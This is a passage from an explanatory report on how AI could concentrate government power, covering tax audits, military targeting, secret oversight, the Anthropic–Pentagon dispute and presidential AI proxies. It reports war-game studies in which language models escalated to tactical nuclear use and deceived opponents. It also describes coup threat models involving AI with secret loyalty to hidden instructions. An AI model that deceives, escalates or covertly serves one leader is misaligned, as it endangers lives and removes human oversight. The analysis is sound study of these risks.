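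The threat of an audit can discourage political donations even if few audits take place. Suppose an audit costs a firm £200,000 in fees and lost time, even if the inspectors find nothing. If the tax office audits one firm in 100 at random each year, the expected cost is £2,000 a year. If the owner believes that donating to an opposition party would raise the risk to one in four, the expected cost rises to £50,000. Many owners would decide not to donate, and courts would have no decision to review because the tax office would have taken no action against them.

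Governments have often used economic discretion in this way, or favoured their friends with it:

- **Credit.** Asim Khwaja and Atif Mian (2005), in *Do Lenders Favor Politically Connected Firms?*, found that politically connected firms in Pakistan borrowed 45% more than others and defaulted 50% more often. Only government banks gave them this preference.
- **Tariff exemptions.** Veljko Fotak and colleagues, in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, studied requests by American companies during the first Trump administration. Firms with political ties to Republicans were more likely to win exemptions, and firms that had donated to Democrats were less likely.
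- **Tax penalties.** In 2009 Turkey's tax authority fined Doğan, a media group whose newspapers had criticised the government, about $2.5 billion. The government denied a political motive. Doğan later sold its newspapers.
- **Jobs.** Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues (2011), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, studied Venezuelans who had signed petitions to remove President Hugo Chávez. After a searchable list of signatories became public, their earnings fell by about 5%.

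None of these cases depended on AI, and only the Venezuelan one relied on a large database. They show that leaders and officials use economic discretion politically, in democracies as well as autocracies. A government could use a model to search every firm's records and coordinate permits, loans and audits against its opponents, though there is no well-documented case of this so far. The Chinese and Hungarian tax data suggest that the necessary records can exist. The Senegal trial suggests that local officials might still ignore a list they did not write.

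An algorithm can also protect firms from this kind of pressure, as long as outsiders can inspect its selection rules and see who has changed a score. Fotak and his colleagues could detect favouritism because the US government published both the companies' requests and its decisions. Researchers could not make a similar comparison if risk scores were unpublished.

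## AI in intelligence, military and domestic security decisions

People singled out by an army or intelligence agency can rarely ask for their file or go to court, as a company that suspects a political audit can, because the evidence is secret and they may never learn that anyone was looking at them. Much as in welfare or tax, software joins records, ranks the results and shows an official the top of the list. But in military and intelligence work a false match can lead to someone's death, and far fewer outsiders are able to find the error.

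### From a sensor to a recommended strike

Rozenshtein describes government AI as a pipeline from collecting data, to analysing it, to acting on it. Project Maven, a US military programme, began in 2017 as a way to search drone video. It now covers every stage from the sensor to the order to fire, and 20 people in the programme now do the work of 2,000.

Military data come from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications. Security agencies can also buy data, including records of people's locations that phone apps collect and brokers sell. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's past locations from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to location data it bought.

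Image-recognition software then marks objects that look like tanks or launchers, and other software works out which reports concern the same object. This second step, called fusion, resembles record linkage but matches reports by place and time instead of name. Suppose one truck in 100 in some area carries a rocket launcher. A satellite image of one truck is ten times more likely if the truck has a launcher than if it does not. An intercepted call from beside the truck is 20 times more likely, and a purchased phone location at the same spot is five times more likely. Multiplying the odds by all three figures raises them from 99 to 1 against to about 10 to 1 in favour, a probability of 91%. But if the call and the location came from the same phone, the software may have counted the same clue twice. Without the purchased record, the probability is only 67%.

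The commander sees a marked truck on a map, a photograph and perhaps a score of 91%. The display may omit the shared phone, the vehicles that ranked lower, and how often the software mistakes a water tank for a launcher in that weather. A minister approving the whole campaign would see even less, probably a statement that the military had high confidence in its targets.

Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg, 2024) reports that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and far less in snow. Newer versions are probably better. An officer told Manson that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. A staff of 2,000 also has many more people who might notice a mistake or refuse a bad order than a staff of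 20.

Automation can save lives too. A targeting map that also shows hospitals and friendly troops could prevent strikes on them. Some attacks also arrive too fast for people to respond. Rozenshtein reports that the US cybersecurity agency's automated systems block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year. Nobody could review each one, but a technician can restore a connection that was blocked by mistake.

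### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls secret government AI a "double black box". *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025) describes the outer box as the secrecy around national security and the inner box as an AI system that is hard to explain, and the two boxes obstruct different overseers.

Secrecy keeps the public, journalists, most legislators and often the courts from scrutinizing security decisions. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the plaintiffs challenged a foreign-intelligence surveillance law. The government did not have to tell them whether it was about to intercept their communications, and the Supreme Court dismissed the challenge because they could not show that it was.

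People with security clearance can get past the secrecy, but they still face the inner box, the opacity of the model itself. If an airstrike hits a wedding, a member of an intelligence committee can ask the analyst who chose the target to explain the decision. A model is harder to question, because its score may depend on billions of numbers and an explanation it writes afterwards may have little to do with them. Rozenshtein adds that congressional staff lack the technical expertise to evaluate such systems. Many researchers who have that expertise lack clearance.

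Patel (2025), reviewing Deeks's book for the legal site Lawfare, writes that its critical question is how to hold the executive accountable for using AI in this setting. Overseers can do this partly by judging a system by its results. Suppose a model recommended 1,000 targets and an investigation later found that 120 were wrong. An inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within, could calculate the 12% error rate without understanding the model, then check whether errors were more common at night or with one type of sensor. If officers had approved 990 of the targets in under a minute each, the inspector would also know that human review had been cursory. These checks require the agency to record each recommendation, the evidence behind it and the person who approved it.

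Inspectors general have exposed secret abuses. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general reported that interrogators had used methods the Justice Department had not authorised. The public could not read even a heavily redacted version of the report until 2008. But inspectors general work inside the executive, and President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

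The House and Senate intelligence committees are independent of the president and can summon officials, withhold funding and write testing requirements into law. Classified briefings are a weaker tool, because members depend on what the agency chooses to present, often cannot bring an outside engineer and may not repeat what they hear. Committees will learn more by asking for error rates and access to the logs than by asking whether the system works. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* argues that making such demands does not imply bad faith by officials, since secrecy also encourages sloppiness and groupthink.

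None of these overseers can intervene in a decision made in milliseconds. In a talk at Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks accepted that the United States and its allies will need to respond to cyber attacks faster than people can, but warned that a clash between automated tools could become a full-scale conflict "almost accidentally".

### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how language models make decisions in a simulated crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. On each turn, a model could choose from actions ranging from surrender and diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. New Scientist reported that the models played 21 games over 329 turns, and that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one designed for the battlefield, in 95% of the games.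 Strategic nuclear attacks, which target an enemy's homeland, were rare.

The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and sometimes deceived them. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than they won concessions. Conflict sped up when both sides had credible reputations, although deterrence theory generally predicts more caution. No model ever gave way or withdrew, even under acute pressure, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

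Earlier studies found similar results. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight imaginary countries, and all five showed some tendency to escalate. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Much of the broad strategy was the same, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed with the scenario. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

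These games are good evidence that training does not reliably make a model as reluctant to use nuclear weapons as human leaders have been since 1945, but weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a strike to a real president. There were only 21 games, and the models had only the information in the prompt. No real lives were at stake, and a model may have responded as if the crisis were a story that needed a climax. Listing nuclear strikes among the options may also make a model more likely to choose them. In the PolicyCast experiments on AI policy, listing an action made simulated negotiators far more likely to take it.

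Governments are also more likely to ask a model to summarise intelligence or draft options than to play the head of state. In that role, a tendency to escalate could produce a briefing with three military options and no diplomatic one. Testing for this would require experiments in which human officials make the decision with and without the model's advice. Payne's simulations were all in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) investigates whether cultural associations in other languages, especially Japanese, can strengthen a model's restraint. If the language of the question can change the advice, a government would need to test its system in the form its staff will use.

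### What Washington and Beijing said about human control

The two countries with the most advanced AI have said that people should stay involved in such decisions. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent ranked this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (quoted in Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

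Neither government appears to have put the military agreement in writing. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no statement released after the talks contained it. ("SI", or super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. A narrower but firmer commitment followed President Biden's meeting with Xi in November 2024, when the White House published a statement that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

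A promise to keep humans "involved" is also weak, because an officer who approves 80 targets an hour is involved in every strike. A promise of human control leaves open which humans are in control, so a president could keep it while directing an automated force alone, with no generals or analysts able to object.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Most of the evidence on security AI concerns its accuracy or legality. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, instead examines whether security AI helps a government control its own people. It uses a database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. It compares these with almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 to find out when local authorities bought facial-recognition technology.

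Purchases of facial recognition technology rose in the quarter after unrest in the same area. Police also bought more of the high-resolution cameras that the technology needs. This suggests that officials saw facial recognition as a way to deal with protest, but it doesn't show that the technology worked. Simply comparing protests before and after a purchase would be misleading, because authorities buy when unrest is high, and the unrest might have died down anyway.

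The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not what the police bought years earlier. To take invented numbers, suppose that fine weather normally raises the number of protests in a city from ten to 14, but only from ten to 12 in a similar city with more facial recognition. The technology might then have prevented two protests. In the actual data, weather that favoured unrest led to less of it in places that had already invested more in the technology than in places that had invested less. The firms that won the contracts also went on to develop more software, including for commercial customers, so spending on political control helped the industry grow.

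The researchers acknowledged that they could not estimate the size of the effect on unrest precisely. Unlike the weather, cities' earlier purchases of facial recognition were not effectively random. A city that bought more may also have had more police officers or stricter censorship, either of which could discourage protest. News reports also miss many protests, and may miss more where control is tightest. The results come from a state where courts and newspapers have little power to stop the police from using the technology, so they are weaker evidence about countries where protesters can sue.

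### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to limit the US government's use of them for domestic surveillance and weapons. The company had sold to US intelligence and defence agencies since 2024. Its terms allowed these agencies to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million with those terms in place. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

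That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic said that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law was not written to address. This resembles Justice Alito's argument about GPS tracking. In both cases, a search can be lawful mainly because nobody thought it affordable when the law was made.

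The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how to fight, within the law, and that a contractor should not add rules. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. Officials also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request an exception. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

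Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would either label it a risk to the military's supply chain or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply goods essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He then formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, which led to cases in two courts.

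#### Two courts, two answers

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The statute in her case concerns the danger that an adversary will sabotage a system. Unrebutted evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, or see what officials asked it. Lin also noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here". Her ruling blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

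The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the other statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's opinions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

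The two courts' views of the technology are easier to reconcile than their rulings. Anthropic cannot switch off a model once it is installed, as Lin found, but training may still lead that model to refuse a task at a bad moment. Testing before use would catch some of these refusals. The courts disagreed more about how far to trust the executive. In April the Washington court had declined to suspend the designation while the country was fighting a war. Judges have tended to show similar deference when presidents claim emergency powers.

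The inner black box, the difficulty of explaining AI, also helped the government. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, later in the majority, called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Deeks treats this difficulty as a reason to supervise the executive more closely, but Rao and her colleague Gregory Katsas suggested that it gave the executive good reason to exclude a supplier it did not trust. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach", Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported.

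On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, even when contractors would supply it, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

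#### Can a supplier restrain a government, and should it?

Anthropic's refusal did little to restrain the Pentagon directly. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. Even while Anthropic's terms were in force, they were only promises in a contract. The double black box kept the company, like the public, from seeing how the Pentagon used Claude, so Anthropic had no sure way to discover a breach.

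The refusal forced a public argument about surveillance and weapons that would otherwise have stayed in private emails, and the lawsuits put many of those emails on the record. But other companies will have noticed the financial risk. Anthropic gave evidence that the measures, if restored, could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A supplier with no close rival would have more leverage. Officials kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, after declaring the company a risk. However, a government that badly needs one model also has more reason to compel the company to provide it.

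Critics object that such leverage is undemocratic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. He adds that voters did not choose Amodei, and that another chief executive might withhold a model for worse reasons, such as protecting sales in a hostile country.

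This objection is strong against a company that wants to approve operations one at a time, because that would put its executives in the chain of command. It is much weaker against a limit written into a contract beforehand, because the government can read it, reject it and buy elsewhere. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Punishing a company for insisting on such terms discourages others from offering them, even when officials would be free to refuse. Still, a contract binds only one supplier, which can change its policy or its management. Congress could write both limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

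## Control over officials and coordination between agencies

A statute or a contract can forbid an order, but somebody still has to notice the order and decline to carry it out. That person has usually been a soldier, a clerk or an analyst, because leaders could do very little without such people. The broadest argument that AI will concentrate state power is that it could end this dependence. It has five premises:

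- Leaders need many people to carry out their decisions.
- Some of those people refuse, delay or leak when they think an order is wrong.
- AI can take over enough of their work to make their objections matter less.
- Unless someone designs it otherwise, AI obeys whoever is in charge of it.
- Legislatures, courts and the press cannot react quickly enough to make up for the loss.

The evidence for these premises is uneven, and some of them are true of one kind of government work and false of another.

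### What officials prevent

Leaders depend on others. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that democracies can collect taxes and keep order only because most citizens cooperate without constant coercion.

This dependence restrains leaders partly because they need many officials, any of whom might resist. Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 officials, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If software does the work of 16 of them, the chance falls to 19%, so a leader can avoid much of the risk without replacing everyone.

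In Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) list scandals that became public because an insider spoke up, including the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq and the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. American law also protects federal employees who refuse to break the law, and those who obey an illegal order risk prosecution under a later president.

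But the same cases show how often people comply. Soldiers at My Lai killed the villagers, and the public did not learn of it for more than a year. Robodebt ran for years after government lawyers had warned that it might be unlawful. An official who expects everyone else to obey also has less reason to resist. The historical record provides stronger evidence that officials expose abuses than that they prevent them.

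### What AI can replace, and whom it obeys

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that advanced AI has yet to transform the US executive branch, and that governments are slow and clumsy at adopting software. But Rozenshtein reports that the number of federal uses of generative AI rose ninefold in a year, and 404 Media's *HHS Asks All Employees to Start Using ChatGPT* describes how the US health department gave ChatGPT to its whole staff. Officials who use a chatbot can still refuse orders, however. Even in the United Arab Emirates, which wants AI agents to run half of its government, the first agents only assisted employees.

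Current AI is best at reading, sorting and drafting text. The physical work of soldiers, police officers and inspectors is much harder to automate, and a leader who wanted to use force would need them. The clerks and analysts who handle files are easier to replace and are also the most likely to come across evidence of wrongdoing. AI may therefore reduce leaks well before it reduces the number of soldiers and police who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

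Researchers disagree about how obedient AI will be by default. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that software has no career, conscience or fear of prison. They expect developers to optimise government systems for obedience and secrecy unless the law requires otherwise. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because there will also be pressure to make it follow laws and ethical norms, especially in government and the military.

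The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon supports both views. Restrictions built into Claude stopped it from doing some government tasks, but the Pentagon could turn to another supplier. A government can also run a model that its developer has released for anyone to download. DOGE used one of these, Meta's Llama 2, and Rozenshtein notes that Meta could not have refused permission. Whoever chooses the model will largely determine how obedient a government's AI is.

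The premise about timing holds best for acts that nobody can undo. Rozenshtein imagines an American military AI that detects a foreign probe of the electricity grid at 3:47 a.m. and disables the attacker's air defences three minutes later. The president hears about it at breakfast, and congressional leaders hear later. No court could have intervened in time, but the president had no control over the operation either. Speed hinders review less when decisions concern money or permits. The ruling on the humanities grants restored them even though it came late.

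### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

Rozenshtein applies the argument to the American presidency and identifies five ways in which AI could strengthen it. Four of them extend what a president can do:

- **Emergency powers.** Attacks that use AI could give presidents a reason to declare emergencies that never end. More than 40 national emergencies are already in force.
- **Complete enforcement.** The Supreme Court presumes that judges cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, because agencies have to ration their staff. If AI removes that scarcity, a president could argue that the constitutional duty to execute the laws faithfully requires punishing every breach.
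- **Persuasion.** The First Amendment does not limit the government's own speech, so a president could send every citizen a stream of personalised messages. Leaked documents describe a system by the Chinese company GoLaxy that monitors millions of posts a day and writes replies.
- **Secrecy.** In national security, the double black box hides AI from overseers.

There is a stronger case that AI could help governments enforce laws completely than that it could help them persuade people. Software that finds every overstayed visa would give officials a list they could act on, whereas a government that can write a million messages may still change few minds.

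#### A proxy for the president

The fifth mechanism increases a president's control over how officials use all these powers. Rozenshtein estimates that a president has time for 20 or 30 major issues and has to delegate the rest. He proposes that a model could act as a "cognitive proxy", applying the president's preferences to decisions the president never sees. The Executive Functions interview with him, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this a presidential "oracle".

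Developers would train a model on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts to predict what the president would want. Agencies would run memos, agendas and draft rules through the model, which would flag any that conflicted with its predictions. The president would occasionally check a few of its judgements, and the developers would correct the model where it was wrong.

Suppose an official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drafts a rule on building in wetlands. The president has never mentioned wetlands but often promises cheap energy. The model infers that the president would want pipelines to go ahead and gives the draft a low score. The official knows that the score will stay on file and weakens the rule, so the White House has changed environmental policy even though no one there read the draft.

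The president's spot checks would be a weak safeguard. If the model reviews a million documents a year and misjudges 3% of them, a president who checks 200 at random will find about six of the 30,000 mistakes. Errors confined to one small office are even easier to miss. If that office produces one document in a thousand, there is an 82% chance the sample will include none of its work. On most subjects, the staff who choose the speeches and write the model's instructions would in effect decide what the president wants. The Ming emperors' secretaries gained a similar influence by drafting the emperors' replies.

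DiNapoli's reply to Rozenshtein, *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), adds that a model centred on the Oval Office could reshape presidential records. This could help overseers, because a phone call from a White House aide may leave no trace, while a proxy could log every score it gave and Congress could require the White House to keep the logs.

#### The unitary executive

Rozenshtein thinks a proxy would make the old constitutional theory of the unitary executive workable. Article II of the US Constitution gives "the executive Power" to "a President", and the theory's supporters conclude that the president must control all executive authority. Their opponents, whom the legal scholarship journal Jotwell calls proponents of executive pluralism, believe Congress may protect some officials and agencies from presidential direction.

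The two sides have fought mainly over the power to fire. In 1926 the Supreme Court affirmed the president's power to remove officials. Less than a decade later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, it let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. Over the past 15 years the Court has moved back towards the unitary view. In January Lev Menand, a law professor at Columbia, warned that the Court might soon adopt a version of that view that would invalidate key provisions in dozens of federal statutes (Legal History Blog, *Menand on the Unitary Executive and the Fed*, 2026).

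The power to fire is of limited use to a president who does not know which employees are ignoring an instruction. A proxy could supply that information. The model would identify the officials who disagreed, and the legal theory would let the president dismiss more of them.

The ruling on the humanities grants suggests one legal obstacle. Congress usually gives a power to a particular agency or official, and no statute had given DOGE's staff any power over the grants. According to LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*, a law firm's summary, the court found that no executive order had done so either. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. PBS News reported that Judge McMahon rejected this, writing that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". A president with a proxy could not blame the model, and the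 model's output would have no legal force until the official who held the power adopted it. Under a strong unitary theory, though, the president could order that official to adopt it.

### Screening grants, jobs and staff

No government is known to have built a complete proxy, but American agencies have used software to apply a president's priorities to long lists of decisions. The clearest example is the Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department. According to the department's 2025 inventory of AI uses, reported by FedScoop, the agency had deployed two Palantir tools to identify job descriptions and grants that conflict with Trump's executive orders on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The stated purpose was to make reviews more efficient and reduce staff workload.

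Simpler software can do much the same. KFF Health News' *In Court Filing, Trump Admin Says It Gutted Research Grants* (2026) reports that the government said it cut research grants based on keywords for DEI and vaccines. A keyword search might flag a study of biodiversity as DEI. A language model can use the context to avoid that mistake, but it still needs a definition of DEI. Without one, ChatGPT labelled an anthology of short stories about the Holocaust by Soviet Jewish writers as DEI.

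Agencies have also used AI on their own staff. In January 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees offering them several more months of pay if they resigned. DOGE used Llama 2 to sort the replies, according to Rozenshtein. A later email asked employees what they had accomplished that week, and DOGE used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein argues that such a system could also be used to judge the tone of a message or the writer's loyalty, and that federal employees have little legal privacy in their work communications.

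It is unclear whether any agency has gone that far. In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* cited sources who said Trump appointees had told EPA managers that DOGE was using AI to search staff messages for hostility to Trump or Elon Musk, who led the DOGE effort. Reuters could not confirm that the system was in use. The EPA said it was not using AI in making personnel decisions with DOGE, but did not directly address surveillance. The privacy group EPIC (2025) opened an investigation into these reports and similar ones about the Department of Veterans Affairs.

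Employees who believe that software reads everything will censor themselves whether or not the software exists, so the rumour alone may have changed behaviour. One manager told staff to "be careful what you say, what you type and what you do", according to a source who spoke to Reuters.

### Does monitoring from above work?

The best experimental evidence on monitoring officials comes from Paraguay, though it concerns how hard officials work rather than how loyal they are. In 2014 the government gave phones with GPS tracking to some of its roughly 200 agricultural agents, who visit and advise farmers. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021), in *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, asked local supervisors which agents they would most like to track, then assigned the phones at random regardless of their answers. This let them measure both the effect of the phones and the value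 of the supervisors' knowledge.

The phones raised the share of farmers who had received a visit in the previous week by 6 percentage points, an increase of 22%. The visits did not get shorter, and farmers were more satisfied. There was no bonus for good results, so being visible to a supervisor was enough to produce the improvement.

All of the gain came from the agents the supervisors had picked, for whom a phone raised the share of farmers visited by 15.4 percentage points. For the other agents, the share fell by 3.6 points with a phone, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The supervisors evidently knew which shirking agents would improve if tracked, and personality tests and measures of ability explained little about their choices.

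The ministry could match supervisors' local knowledge by using the results of the experiment. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that giving phones to the 75% of agents whom supervisors ranked highest would raise visits by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 points for the same number of phones given out at random. Using the experiment's results to predict which agents would respond could raise visits by 9 points, with phones for only 70% of agents. A central office that runs experiments on its own staff may therefore need its middle managers less. It would do best to leave some agents untracked, because monitoring makes some people work less.

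The same paper cites contrary evidence from India. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2018) found that extra inspections of randomly chosen factories did not significantly reduce pollution compared with fewer inspections of factories that officials chose themselves. Monitoring also works best on things a phone can record. A ministry can count farm visits, but it would struggle to tell an official who deliberately misplaces an unlawful order from one who is merely slow.

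### Singular loyalty

Rozenshtein's president still governs through officials, but Forethought considers what could happen if AI replaced them. Its main concern is singular loyalty, which means that an AI system obeys one leader rather than the law or the institution. A human army has many members who might refuse to surround a parliament, while an army of robots with singular loyalty would have none. A coup might not need the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep the rest from intervening.

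Forethought does not expect this loyalty by default, but gives three reasons why it might develop. First, leaders have an interest in obedient systems even if they have no plan to seize power. Second, the right behaviour is hard to specify, because a head of state usually has legitimate authority over the armed forces, and lawyers may disagree about whether an order is legal. Third, in a war or other crisis, a government may deploy systems before anyone has settled what they should do when the leader's orders conflict with the law.

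Forethought distinguishes this open loyalty from secret loyalty, in which a system appears to serve the public but follows hidden instructions from someone such as the head of the company that made it. A legislature can at least debate an openly loyal system before paying for it.

The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and on robots that can replace soldiers. In April 2025 Forethought said these capabilities were far beyond the systems of the time but plausible within five or ten years. Models have since become much better at finding software flaws, but no army has robots that could replace its infantry, so a leader who wants to use force at home still has to persuade people to use it. The more immediate danger, which Forethought also describes, is that a head of state could install loyal software in an institution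 meant to check the executive, such as an electoral commission.

### A slower route without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the state even if no leader tries to take it. They give two reasons why governments serve their citizens: citizens have explicit controls such as elections, and states need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Historically, this need has encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights.

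Competition could gradually remove that need. A state that automates its army and administration may gain an advantage over its rivals, so its rivals do the same. As AI does more of the economy's work, more tax revenue comes from the companies that run the AI and less from wages. Elections continue, but ministers increasingly ask AI which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean. Citizens may be richer and safer, but strikes and protests lose their force because the state no longer needs the people taking part.

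Kulveit and colleagues cite as evidence states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. The comparison is reasonable but incomplete. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so strong institutions can survive a government's financial independence from its citizens. Voters might also stop supporting automation once they saw its effects. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence policy and public opinion.

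The three accounts make different predictions:

| | Rozenshtein | Forethought | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intent** | A president wants more control, but need not plan to break the law | A leader or small group seizes power | Nobody has to want the outcome |
| **Speed** | Control builds up step by step | Preparation may be slow, but the coup itself can be sudden | Gradual throughout |
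| **AI required** | Today's tools, or those of the next few years | Better than top human experts, with robots for the military route | Steady improvement until AI can replace people in most work |
| **Who gains power** | The president | One person or a few | Possibly no human being |

A safeguard against one of these dangers may do little about another. Spreading control of military AI among several commanders would make a coup harder, but it would not stop a president from screening every permit. It also would not help if all the commanders came to rely on AI advice that none of them could evaluate.

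### Coordination without a decision

A leader can also gain power when agencies act together. Often they should, since a flood or an epidemic does not fit within one department. In *Pooling Powers*, the legal scholar Daphna Renan (2015) describes one form of cooperation, called pooling, which the executive sets up without instructions from Congress. Two or more agencies remain separate but combine legal powers, expertise or other resources to do something none of them could do alone.

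Cybersecurity is one of her examples. The National Security Agency (NSA) had the government's best experts, but legal and political constraints kept it from leading the protection of power stations and banks inside the United States. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could lead but lacked the expertise. The two agencies signed a memorandum that let DHS use the NSA's expertise, and Congress later ratified it in legislation.

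Agencies can also use one another's powers as leverage. Undersea cables carry almost all communications between continents, and a company needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission to land one in the United States. A group of security officials called Team Telecom negotiates with foreign-owned applicants while their applications are pending. It may ask them to keep customer data in the country, let the government approve a director or accept inspections. The commission then makes the licence conditional on the agreement. This lets Team Telecom regulate these companies, although no statute gives it that power.

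Renan thinks pooling is often a good response to rigid divisions between agencies. But it can weaken accountability, because rules written for one agency may not bind its partner, and courts supervise pooling unevenly. She would keep pooling but wants better rules for it.

Unaccountable coordination is narrower than pooling, and occurs when agencies act together through shared data or models without a decision that a legislature, court or the public can examine. The cooperation between the NSA and DHS does not qualify, because Congress could read and change the memorandum they signed. Nor does the tax authority's agreement to give addresses to immigration officers, because a judge could examine records of both the agreement and the transfers. SAVE came closer in the months before the agencies published their Privacy Act notices.

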